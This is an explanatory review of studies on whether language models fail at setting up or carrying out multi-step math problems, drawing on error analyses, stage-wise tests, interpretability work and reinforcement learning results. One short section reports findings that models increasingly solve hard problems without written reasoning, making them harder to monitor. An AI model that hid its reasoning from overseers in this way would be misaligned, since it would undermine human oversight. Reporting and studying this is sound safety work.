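# Where language models fail on multi-step quantitative problems: setting up the problem or carrying out the steps

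## What are formulation and execution, and how can one tell which failed?

To solve a quantitative problem, such as a school word problem or an engineering estimate, a language model first has to turn the text into the right quantities, relations and equations. This is called *formulation*. The model then has to carry out the operations that the formulation calls for, including arithmetic, algebra and keeping track of intermediate results. This is called *execution*.

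A wrong final answer can result from a failure in either formulation or execution, and the remedy depends on which one failed. For example, a calculator fixes arithmetic errors but doesn't help if the equation was set up incorrectly.

Most of the evidence comes from models that write out their working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solve many more word problems when the prompt includes a few examples with intermediate steps. They called such written steps a *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1, is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

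Researchers often use the same few test sets. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. SVAMP has one-step school problems, some with an irrelevant number added. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger set that ranges from secondary school to early university level. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly competition for strong high-school students. Most published diagnoses tested models older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so their percentages apply to the models tested and are not limits on current ones.

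### The stages, on one example

Suppose a shop buys 40 lamps at 15 pounds each. It sells 30 of them at a 40% markup and the other 10 at 10% below cost. What profit does it make?

The first step is *parameter extraction*, which means picking the right values out of the text. In the lamp problem, 40 is both a count of lamps and a percentage, and a careless reader can confuse the two. The next step is *formula recall*, which means retrieving from memory whatever the problem needs but does not state. The lamp problem requires only knowing that a markup is a percentage of cost and that profit is revenue less cost. In physics, recall can be most of the problem. For example, finding a pendulum's period from its length requires knowing that T = 2π√(L/g) and that g is about 9.8 metres per second squared.

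With the values and relations in hand, the solver writes the formulation:

profit = 30 × 15 × 0.4 − 10 × 15 × 0.1

A *plan* puts the steps in order without doing them: find the gain on the 30 lamps, find the loss on the 10, subtract. Execution gives 180, then 15, then 165. The solver must then report the answer, which can also go wrong. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) reviewed by hand 583 wrong answers to MATH problems from Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. In 37 cases, the model had derived the right value but reported a different one.

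In the lamp problem, a solver who takes the 10% off the marked-up price of 21 pounds instead of the cost of 15 makes a formulation error. The last 10 lamps then sell for 18.90 each, a gain of 3.90 instead of a loss of 1.50, and the profit comes out at 180 + 39 = 219. Every calculation is correct, but the setup is wrong. A second solver makes an execution error by writing the right expression but working out 30 × 15 × 0.4 as 160, which gives 160 − 15 = 145. Using a calculator would correct the second solver's answer to 165 but would not change the first solver's answer.

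### Where authors draw the lines

Errors in real solutions are often hard to classify. A solver that writes 0.01 for 10% may have misread the problem, forgotten what a percentage is, or made a calculation mistake. Researchers classify such errors differently.

Many researchers start from the mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, which divides problem solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying out the plan and looking back. *SMART* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of language models based on Pólya's steps. It notes that Newman's error analysis, which educators use to find where pupils go wrong on word problems, follows much the same sequence. Pólya's scheme has no obvious place for writing the equation, which *SMART* counts as devising the plan. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues,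 2025) recognises only two skills, "abstract formulation" and "arithmetic computation", so it treats choosing the steps and writing the expression as a single act. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) instead makes understanding what the problem asks a separate stage before planning.

Studies disagree most about how to classify errors in recalling formulas. *CogMath* (2025) counts shaky knowledge as a weakness of the solving stage and gives it as the main reason GPT-4 passed only 53.2% of that stage's tests on MATH. Yoshida and colleagues put misremembered formulas in a separate category, knowledge. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether models can find mistakes in solutions, groups misapplied formulas with wrong arithmetic. Studies disagree nearly as much about the choice of method. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classifies it as planning, whereas Yoshida and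 colleagues treat a bad choice of strategy as a failure of logic.

These conventions can change the conclusion. Yoshida and colleagues assigned 634 error labels to their 583 wrong answers, since some answers contained several kinds of error. Misunderstanding the problem accounts for 185 labels, or 29%. Counting the 32 knowledge errors and the 95 cases in which the model misapplied a theorem or picked an unsuitable strategy as formulation failures too raises the share to 49%. Calculation, counting and algebra errors account for 135 labels, or 21%, under either convention. It is safer to list formula recall and choice of method separately than to count them as formulation or execution without saying so.

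### Labelling the errors in written solutions

The most direct way to locate a failure is to read the solution and mark what went wrong. Wei and colleagues did this by hand in 2022 for 50 GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B, a Google model, had answered wrongly. They sorted the problems by the change that would make the written reasoning correct. In 4 of the 50 (8%), fixing the arithmetic was enough. In 8 (16%), the words were right but a number in the equation was wrong. One of these problems was to find the yearly pay of someone who coaches 15 hours a week for 50 weeks at 30 dollars an hour, and the model multiplied 15 by 30 and labeled the result as hours. In 11 (22%), a single step was missing. The remaining 27 (54%) needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood the text, and 8 of those were also incoherent.

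By that count, LaMDA failed overwhelmingly at setting up the problem. But while a calculation error was the only mistake in 8% of the failed solutions, another 34% contained one alongside some other error, so 42% had bad arithmetic. When the researchers ran the model's equations through a calculator, its score on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to a little under 18%. If arithmetic alone caused 8% of failures, the gain should have been about 7 points. The mismatch may be chance, since the 8% is based on only four solutions.

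The same researchers examined 45 errors made by a second Google model, PaLM 62B, and checked which ones the larger PaLM 540B avoided. The larger model avoided 12 of the 18 errors that came from a missing step, but only 6 of the 20 that came from a misunderstanding.

Scores have risen considerably since then. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, solves 96.8% of GSM8K. Labelling errors is still difficult, partly because errors hide each other. *ProcessBench* records only the earliest wrong step because it considers everything after that debatable, since a later step can follow properly from a false premise and still lead to a wrong answer. The rule is sensible, but it can make the label depend on the order in which a solver works. For example, a solver of the lamp problem might take the 10% off the marked-up price and also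 compute 180 as 160, arriving at 199. If this solver writes out the whole expression before calculating, the first error is one of formulation. If it deals with the 30 lamps first and then the other 10, the first error is the 160, which is execution. The two mistakes are the same in both versions, and correcting only one still leaves a wrong answer.

Reading solutions by hand is slow, so researchers often have another model label the errors. Srivatsa and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions. The best accuracy was 55% on grade-school problems and 43% on MATH problems, rising to 64% and 50% when the models were given the reference solution. Random guessing gives 18% and 10%. When the solver had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred, but they showed no such tendency with calculation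 errors. A model with this bias will sometimes miss a misreading and mark a later step as the first error.

Newer judges can lean the opposite way. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classify school pupils' errors in 100 transcribed tutoring dialogues. The categories included "conceptual gap", a wrong mathematical idea, and "procedural slip", the right strategy with wrong execution. The models over-diagnosed conceptual gaps and agreed with each other far more than with people. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored between 0.755 and 0.781, while each model scored between 0.524 and 0.597 against the human labels. A second model's agreement with the first is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence on slips is thin, since the human raters found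 only six, and children's halting speech is harder to interpret than a model's typed solution. The two trained raters also reached only 0.588 with each other before they discussed their disagreements. Their codebook tells labellers to take the first category that fits and lists conceptual gap before procedural slip, so a pupil who makes both mistakes is counted only under conceptual gap.

Models show a similar weakness in grading. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), every model judge severely misgraded at least 26% of real students' solutions, while human graders using the same marking scheme had no severe disagreements.

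Some studies have found close agreement between model judges and people. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) used four coarse error types on school problems in Chinese and Yoruba, and human annotators agreed with the model's labels in about 91% to 100% of cases. The annotators were checking existing labels, which is easier than labelling from scratch. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, used 17 error codes on harder problems and found 88.0% agreement between a model labeller and two people, against 86.8% between the people themselves. Raw percentages are inflated when most codes do not apply to most solutions, because two labellers who both leave a code unmarked count as agreeing. Still, on that sample the model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. A model judge seems usable with few categories and simple problems, but where the boundary between categories is disputed,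 there is no firm human verdict to compare it with.

If a model writes the same wrong equation on every attempt, that suggests a systematic fault in formulation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this sign in a table of diagnostic hypotheses, but notes that the pattern of errors alone does not identify the cause.

All labelling is open to a more general doubt, because it relies on the chain of thought that the model writes before its answer. Wei and colleagues themselves left open how far that text describes the computation that produced the answer.

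### Testing each stage as a separate task

Cheng and colleagues test formulation and execution separately by giving the model several versions of each question. In one problem, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes, and the model must find how much she earns. In the original version, it must give the final answer, 10. In the computation version, it receives the expression 12 × (50/60) and must evaluate it. In the "numerical abstraction" version, it receives the story and must give the expression without evaluating it. A symbolic version replaces 12 and 50 with *x* and *y*, so the correct answer is *x* × (*y*/60) and requires no arithmetic. Comparing accuracy across the versions shows which skill is weaker, without anyone having to interpret flawed working.

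The weakness of testing the parts separately is that a model may pass both tests but fail to combine the parts, or may solve the whole problem without using either part in the form tested. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and then examine the model's internal activity for signs that it forms an expression before computing.

A separate task for testing formulation can also require other skills. Hou and colleagues have models restate each problem in SMT-LIB, a formal language for automatic solvers, then run the solver to check whether it gives the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B passed on 9% of the problems. It answered 45% of the same problems correctly in the ordinary way, so it must have been able to set up some of the 91% it failed. Many of those failures probably came from a lack of fluency in the notation.

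Multiplying a model's scores on the formalisation and arithmetic tests gives a rough check on whether the tests isolate the two stages. If they do, and success at one stage is independent of success at the other, the product should be close to the model's ordinary accuracy. For GPT-5 the product is 93.4% × 98.5%, or 92%, and its ordinary accuracy was 94.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B the product is below 6%, while its ordinary accuracy was 45%. Separate tests of this kind seem informative when a model can use the required format well, but can badly underestimate a model that can't.

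### Comparing the formulation with the answer

Instead of comparing averages, one can ask how the stages go together problem by problem. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, who built a test set called ContextMATH by hiding competition problems in stories, define two ratios for this. Let *F* mean that the model's formulation of a problem is correct, and *R* that its final answer is correct. Then

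sufficiency = P(*R* | *F*)

necessity = P(*F* | *R*)

Sufficiency is the share of correctly formulated problems that the model also answers correctly. If it is low, the model often sets up the problem correctly but gets the wrong answer, which suggests that execution failed. Necessity is the share of correctly answered problems that the model also formulates correctly. If it is high, the model rarely reaches a correct answer without a correct formulation.

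The researchers obtain *F* by prompting the model to state the problem's mathematics without the story. Another model, o1-mini, judges whether this formulation is equivalent to the original problem, and its verdicts matched human ones in over 90% of the cases they checked. Because the model writes this formulation separately from solving the problem, it may differ from the one the model relies on when solving. GPT-5's average necessity was 85.6%, meaning that the requested formulation was judged wrong in about one in seven solved cases. Some of those will be mistakes by the judge. In others, the model presumably had a workable set-up while solving but failed to reproduce it when asked.

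Measured sufficiency can mislead badly when the formulation a model gives on request differs from the one it uses in solving. Suppose a model formulates problems correctly half the time, never makes an execution error, and produces formulations on request that are independent of those it uses in solving. Its accuracy is 50%. Its measured sufficiency, the share of problems it solves among those it formulates correctly on request, is also 50%, because a correct formulation on request doesn't make the one used in solving any more likely to be correct. A reader would wrongly conclude from that figure that execution fails half the time.

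An example from Wei and colleagues shows how much the two formulations can differ. Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. When the prompt called for an equation only, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. When it could reason in sentences, it found 5 points for the second half and the correct total of 9. A model that works in sentences sets up and computes one piece at a time, so a complete formulation may not exist until the problem is nearly finished. Correctly evaluated, the faulty expression 4 + 20 × 0.25 also equals 9, so a calculator would have given the right answer despite the wrong formulation, and any test that scores formulations by their final value would have passed it.

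### Supplying one stage from outside

The last approach is to help the model with one part of the problem and see which errors remain. If the model receives a correct equation, the remaining errors are errors of execution. If a program does the calculating, most of the remaining errors are in the formulation or the plan. Such help is called a *scaffold*, and the change in accuracy measures how much the lack of it was lowering the model's accuracy. Of the four approaches, this is the closest to an experiment, because researchers change something and observe the effect.

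Giving a model help also changes the task. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scaffolds that make models reason in executable form, and found that violations of the required protocol and code that did not run replaced opaque reasoning errors. The measured effect of such a scaffold therefore combines the benefit of the help with the errors the new format causes. A supplied equation can also give away too much. The expression 30 × 15 × 0.4 − 10 × 15 × 0.1 is a formulation of the lamp problem, but it is also nearly a plan for solving it.

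A subtler difficulty remains even when the scaffold is perfect: how much blame a stage receives can depend on the order of repair. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that formulation succeeds on 50% of problems and execution on 70%, independently of each other, and that the answer is right only when both succeed. Accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. Out of 100 problems:

| | Execution succeeds | Execution fails |
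|---|---|---|
| Formulation succeeds | 35 (solved) | 15 |
| Formulation fails | 35 | 15 |

Repairing formulation first raises accuracy from 35% to 70%, and repairing execution afterwards adds the last 30 points. The two stages then appear about equally responsible for the failures. Repairing execution first raises accuracy from 35% to only 50%, and repairing formulation afterwards adds the other 50 points. Formulation then appears responsible for more than three times as many failures as execution. The model is the same in both cases, but the estimates differ because the 15 problems on which both stages fail always count towards the second repair.

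The same 15 problems also complicate labelling. If the model writes its equation before it calculates, labelling each failure by its first error attributes all 15 to formulation, for a total of 50 of the 65 failures, or 77%. An experiment that supplies only the formulation will recover 35 of the 65, or 54%. Two careful studies of the same model could therefore report 77% and 54% and appear to contradict each other. One compromise is to average over both orders, which attributes 42.5 of the 65 failures to formulation and 22.5 to execution.

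Independence is also a generous assumption, since a problem that is hard to formulate is likely to be hard to execute too. If every execution failure instead falls on a problem that the model also formulated wrongly, accuracy is 50% and a perfect calculator would not raise it, even though execution still fails on 30 problems in 100.

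## Which stage fails on school-level mathematics?

The stage at which language models fail on school-level mathematics depends largely on whether they can write out their working. Models that must answer immediately fail at execution far more often than at formulation. When they write out their steps, most of their errors on ordinary grade-school problems are in reasoning, though calculation errors return when the numbers are large. The evidence on harder school problems is less clear, partly because researchers count different things as execution.

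### Answering without written working

Cheng and colleagues tested seven models on their four versions of each question (original, arithmetic only, numerical expression and symbolic expression). The models were Llama-3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in it. The questions came from the GSM8K test set and all of SVAMP. At first the models had to answer directly, without a chain of thought.

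On GSM8K, the models wrote the right expression much more often than they evaluated one correctly. A typical model could turn the question about Weng's pay into 12 × (50/60) but could not reliably give the value, 10. On SVAMP, where each problem takes a single operation, even the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models did the arithmetic well, often better than they wrote the expression. So execution was the weaker stage only when a problem took several operations.

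The comparison also gives formulation some advantage. A model writes an expression one symbol at a time, and each symbol comes from a fresh pass through the network that can use the symbols already there, so the expression itself serves as written working. To answer "10" directly, the model has to finish the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. The test shows most clearly that these models could not do several operations without writing out intermediate steps.

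Cheng and colleagues then let four of the models write a chain of thought and measured the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points:

| Version of the question | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical expression | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
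| Symbolic expression | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

They conclude that a chain of thought mainly helps with computation. The gains in symbolic formulation were small even though the models had room to improve. Without a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B wrote the right symbolic expression for 45.7% of problems and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%.

The symbolic version probably understates how well a model can set up a problem, however. With a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B reached 56.7% on it, while its accuracy on the original questions rose by 64.8 points and so must have ended at 64.8% or higher. The model therefore solved at least 8% of the problems but could not express them in letters when asked, so the format itself is probably part of the difficulty. Using random letters instead of *x*, *y*, *z* also lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy from 45.7% to 41.0%. The numerical version keeps the original wording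 and numbers, so its average gain of 17.6 points may be the better guide to how much written reasoning helps formulation.

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so some of the gain on the original questions may also reflect problems that were in the models' training data, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Evidence from inside the model

Cheng and colleagues checked whether a model combines the two skills in that order when it answers a question. They looked at the internal activity of three models on 3,600 simple generated problems, which came in closely matched pairs. In one pair, for example, a person who owns some stuffed animals gets more from a relative in one problem and gives some away in the other.

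A language model splits text into words or pieces of words, called *tokens*, and passes them through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3 8B). Each layer updates a long list of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state*. Within a layer, attention copies information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, the hidden state at the last position determines the next token.

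The researchers' first tool was *logit attribution*. It applies the model's final scoring step early, to the hidden state *h* at some intermediate layer:

logit(*t*) = ⟨*W*[*t*], LN(*h*)⟩

Here LN rescales the hidden state, and *W*[*t*] is the list of numbers the model uses to score the token *t*. If "+" or "add" scores highly at a layer, the hidden state there probably encodes that this is an addition problem. In Llama-3 8B, the operator appeared at the last position around layers 13 and 14, and the two numbers appeared around layers 15 and 16. The computation began around layer 18, mostly in the MLPs.

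A high score shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it. The researchers therefore used *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose one problem requires 5 + 3 and a matching problem requires 5 − 3. If copying a single state from the addition run into the subtraction run moves the answer from 2 towards 8, that state affects the choice of operation. The researchers scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (full recovery of the answer 8). The effect began to rise at about layer 13 when the problems differed in operation, and at layers 15 and 16 when they had the same operation but different numbers.

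In the most telling experiment, the researchers took states from a run on 5 + 3 and inserted them into a run on 11 − 7. At layers 13 and 14, the inserted state should contain the addition but not yet the 5 and the 3, so the model should compute 11 + 7 = 18. The probability of 18 rose at these layers, peaking at layer 14. From layer 15, the inserted state also contained the 5 and the 3, so 18 became less likely and 8 more likely. By layer 18, the model answered 8 with near certainty.

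The transfer worked even from problems without numbers. When the researchers inserted a state from a problem whose answer was *x* − *y* into a run on 5 + 3, the model changed its answer to 2. The transfer worked about as well between unrelated stories, and with multiplication and division. The model therefore seems to represent the operation in a form that does not depend on the numbers or story, and to apply it afterwards. Cheng and colleagues call this *abstract-then-compute*. They found the same order in Qwen2.5 7B (operation around layers 18 to 20, computation from 22 or 23) and 14B (layers 29 to 32, then 36).

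These results all come from problems with one or two operations, answered in a single step. The two-operation results cover only the Qwen models, because Llama-3 8B solved just 16.5% of those problems. Models might handle a six-step GSM8K problem quite differently.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) extended the approach to longer problems. They tested the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems in which researchers can vary the names and numbers. They split the process into four stages: stripping away the story (ending at about layer 22), choosing the operations (layer 36), inserting the numbers (layer 40), and computing (layer 80). A simple classifier could detect story words such as "Janet" or "ducks" in the hidden state with 78% accuracy before layer 22, but with only 53%, roughly chance, from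 that layer on. Operand numbers became detectable at layer 40.

Cheng and colleagues found the same order, in which the model chooses its operations before it inserts the numbers. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote out its reasoning first, the loss of story words at layer 22 appeared again. The later signals were harder to interpret because the written text already contained the numbers and the answer.

### Newer models without visible reasoning

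Models' ability to solve problems without writing out the steps has changed a great deal. Qu and Gomes report that Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024, solved 24.1% of the grade-school problems in GSM-Symbolic when it had to answer directly and 95.0% when it could write out its steps.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier tested models could solve this way would take an estimated 6 minutes.

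*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI researchers including Pachocki, 2026) links the ability to reason without writing out steps to the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predicted text better after this phase also reasoned better in this way, and some changes to the network's design helped too.

The severe bottleneck that Cheng and colleagues found in mental arithmetic is therefore a finding about 2024 models with up to 32 billion parameters. To solve a 40-minute problem silently, a model has to set it up and carry it out without writing out any intermediate steps. The figures count solved problems without separating the two stages, so they don't show which one now fails first.

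### When models write out their steps

Language models mostly do mathematics with written reasoning, and the balance between the stages is different when they do. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, took 250 GSM8K questions, replaced the numbers with variables, and generated 2,000 new versions of each, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers from 1 to 9,999. Six models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B, answered them using a chain of thought.

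To classify a wrong answer, the researchers had another model rewrite the solution with variables in place of numbers. If the resulting formula matched the correct one, the solver had reasoned properly and only miscalculated. Otherwise they counted a reasoning error, even if the solution also contained bad arithmetic. These are the averages over the six models:

| Numbers in the question | Solutions with only calculation errors | Solutions with reasoning errors | Calculation errors as a share of all errors |
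|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 9.9% | 25.0% |
| 1 to 99 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 59.0% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 44.8% | 19.2% | 71.6% |

With the original numbers, three quarters of the errors were in the reasoning. With numbers of up to four digits, 71.6% were in the calculation, although the stories and the required steps were the same. The 71.6% is more convincing because the method leans towards finding reasoning errors: it counts mixed cases as reasoning errors, and the rewriting succeeded only about 90% of the time.

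Larger numbers also nearly doubled the rate of reasoning errors. The size of the numbers would not affect a model that set up problems by recognising their structure alone, so Yang and colleagues' result is some evidence against a clean separation of the stages. Part of the increase may come from the models' familiarity with the original 250 questions, which were from GSM8K's public training set. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, also made very few errors to compare on the original numbers. It got only 7 of the 250 questions wrong, 3 through calculation and 4 through reasoning. On the versions with numbers up to 9,999, its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 52.1%.

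Equation-only training offers another way to look at written steps. Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K solutions from which they had removed all the words. In one problem, Betty has half of the 100 dollars she needs for a wallet. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents twice as much. The training solution was just

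100/2 = 50
15 × 2 = 30
100 − 50 − 30 − 15 = 5

The trained model answered 67.85% of GSM8K problems correctly. When a program recalculated the model's equations, the score was 67.63%. Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the difficulty lies in writing the right equations, not in the arithmetic. The program may have corrected some answers and spoiled others, but arithmetic errors cannot have lowered the overall score much. This fits the earlier results well. Each line requires only one or a few operations on small numbers, and the model writes down each intermediate result before it continues.

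A version with letters in place of numbers supports the same explanation. The model wrote equations such as *v*₀/*v*₁ = *v*₂ and had to work out the final value without seeing the intermediate ones. It answered 52.46% of problems correctly, while a program evaluating its equations got 58.91%. Without the intermediate numbers written out, execution errors again lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

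Removing the words also lowered accuracy. The same model scored 76.95% when trained on ordinary worded solutions, about 9 points more than when trained on numeric equations alone. Recalculating the equations recovered none of that loss, so most of it presumably came from worse setups. Written explanation therefore probably helps with setup more than the 6.7-point gain on symbolic expressions suggests, at least in a model of this size after this kind of training.

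Misleading text can make formulation the weaker stage even in a fairly strong model. Qu and Gomes added a clause to each problem that looked relevant but wasn't. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, and the smaller Gemma-2-9B's fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. A neutral clause containing the same extra numbers lowered Llama's accuracy only to 89.8%.

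Qu and Gomes found that distracting clauses led Llama astray while it was choosing its operations, before it inserted the numbers or calculated anything. They took 346 pairs in which Llama solved the neutral version and failed the distracting one, and copied the hidden states of the neutral question into the run on the distracting one. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it restored only a tenth. For distracting clauses, this is direct evidence against Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that such drops on altered problems may come mainly from arithmetic errors.

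They also identified 297 attention heads, small units that move information between positions, that seemed to take part in this choice. Switching them off reduced accuracy to 2% on problems the model normally solved, whereas switching off 297 other heads left it at 98%. Two annotators who did not know which heads were off read samples of the failures. They agreed that the model had used a wrong operation or left one out in 91% of the sampled failures with the chosen heads off, compared with 10% with the other heads off.

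In one problem, for example, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, and the model has to find how long it takes to cover the whole city, which is 5,572 minutes. With the chosen heads turned off, the model worked out the time per mile correctly but never multiplied it by 42, and answered 398. With other heads turned off, it followed the right method but answered 5,570.

Written reasoning thus prevents many of the execution errors on school questions with small numbers, and the errors that remain are more often in the setup. This agrees with the hand-labelled LaMDA solutions from 2022, few of which failed on arithmetic alone. Cao and colleagues similarly found that setup is the main weakness when a competition problem is hidden in a story.

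### Plans and execution on MATH-500

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tested models on harder problems, with written reasoning, and concluded instead that execution is the main bottleneck. They ran Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH-500, with 64 attempts at each problem.

GPT-4.1-mini did the grading. It first summarised the reference solution as a few general steps without any of the mathematics, such as writing both sides of an equation with the same base and then equating the exponents. It then read a model's solution and judged whether the solution attempted this approach, ignoring mathematical errors. If so, it judged whether the solution carried out the steps without a critical error. This gives two grades:

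plan grade = solutions that follow the reference approach / all solutions

execution grade = solutions carried out correctly / solutions that follow the reference approach

Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a valid plan for most problems. Larger models planned only moderately better, but their execution grades rose much more steeply with model size. Qin and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large amounts of text is enough to teach the usual approaches to high-school mathematics. MATH-500 problems take three or four steps on average and mostly have one standard method, so a model that recognises the type of problem already has much of the plan. The researchers expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions.

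They define "execution" broadly, however, as requiring mathematical knowledge, contextual reasoning and logical consistency as well as correct calculation. By this definition, a model fails at execution if it claims a triangle has six sides, misremembers an identity or draws a conclusion that does not follow. Yoshida and colleagues, who put such errors in separate categories, found more misunderstandings than calculation errors among Llama-3.3-70B's failures on MATH. Both results could be right, since the models differ greatly in size, but the definitions alone would lead to different results.

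It is also doubtful that a plan inferred from a finished solution measures planning. A model may produce all the expected steps because each line suggests the next, without planning the whole solution. The grader is given the reference approach and told to overlook errors, so it may also find a plan in an attempt that could never have worked.

The grading can err in the opposite direction too. One solution was marked as having a wrong plan because it used algebra where the reference used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and another because it tested a possible root by substitution instead of simplifying the equation. Both solutions were poor, but the stated reason for failing them was their departure from the reference. A correct solution that used an unusual method could be failed for the same reason.

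The result hardly reflects formulation, because most MATH problems are already stated in mathematical language. A model that knows to equate exponents may still be unable to find the exponential equation in a paragraph about bacteria. The plan grade is better read as measuring whether a model recognises a familiar type of problem and tries the usual method. A more direct test of planning would have one model write the plan and another carry it out, as some studies of models of different sizes do.

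Qin and colleagues do show convincingly that small models are unreliable when following a familiar method. They drew the 64 attempts at each problem as a tree that branches wherever the wording diverges, and inspected 30 of these trees. In one, the chance of a correct answer depended heavily on whether Qwen2.5-1.5B had written "unit" or "block", a choice with no mathematical significance.

### What reinforcement learning improves

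Qin and colleagues also asked which stage improves with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, a common method in which the model writes several solutions to each training problem (eight in this case) and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of the more successful solutions.

GRPO mainly made the model more consistent. Before GRPO, the share of correct attempts depended strongly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Afterwards, the share was almost the same at every temperature. The gains were largest on problems the model could already solve some of the time. On test problems, the biggest improvement was about 35 points, where the original model had succeeded in roughly 60% of attempts. GRPO improved the execution grade more than the plan grade. It reduced elementary mathematical mistakes and basic errors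 of logic, but made little difference to mistakes about high-school mathematics.

GRPO training brought no new successes on test problems that the original model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Qin and colleagues call this a "coverage wall" and attribute it to a lack of planning skill. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6% chance of solving it in 64, so the original model may still have been able to solve some of these problems, though rarely.

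Later studies mostly confirm that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before such training and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and it succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token with one from its trained version wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that training had also narrowed the range of solutions the model produced.

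Zhang and colleagues' result gives weaker support to the claim that training improves *execution*. The base model generated about 96% of each solution itself, and the few tokens it borrowed could be choices of method as easily as corrections of errors.

A more basic objection to the wall is that the chance of finishing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out. Suppose a problem has ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve it about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably fail all of 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem in 35% of attempts. Better execution would have made a seemingly unsolvable problem solvable without any new planning skill. So if GRPO improved execution and the model still solved no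 new problems, either the improvement on the hardest problems was too small or those problems needed something the model lacked.

Some studies do report progress on such problems. *ReSI-Math* (2026) reports that three stages of reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems a model failed on every attempt from 18 to 12, and raised the number of correct attempts from 37 to 128 out of 448. If the attempts were spread evenly, each problem had fewer than 25, so the original model might have solved some of the 18 given the 64 attempts that Qin and colleagues used.

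Teaching planning explicitly may also help. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compares two forms of GRPO that prompt the model to plan first, one of which also supplies a vocabulary of general problem-solving strategies. For a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, adding the strategies raised average accuracy from 42.8% to 49.8% and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 69.7% to 72.1%. The second gain is small, but the same measure improved in 14 of 15 comparisons across models and test sets.

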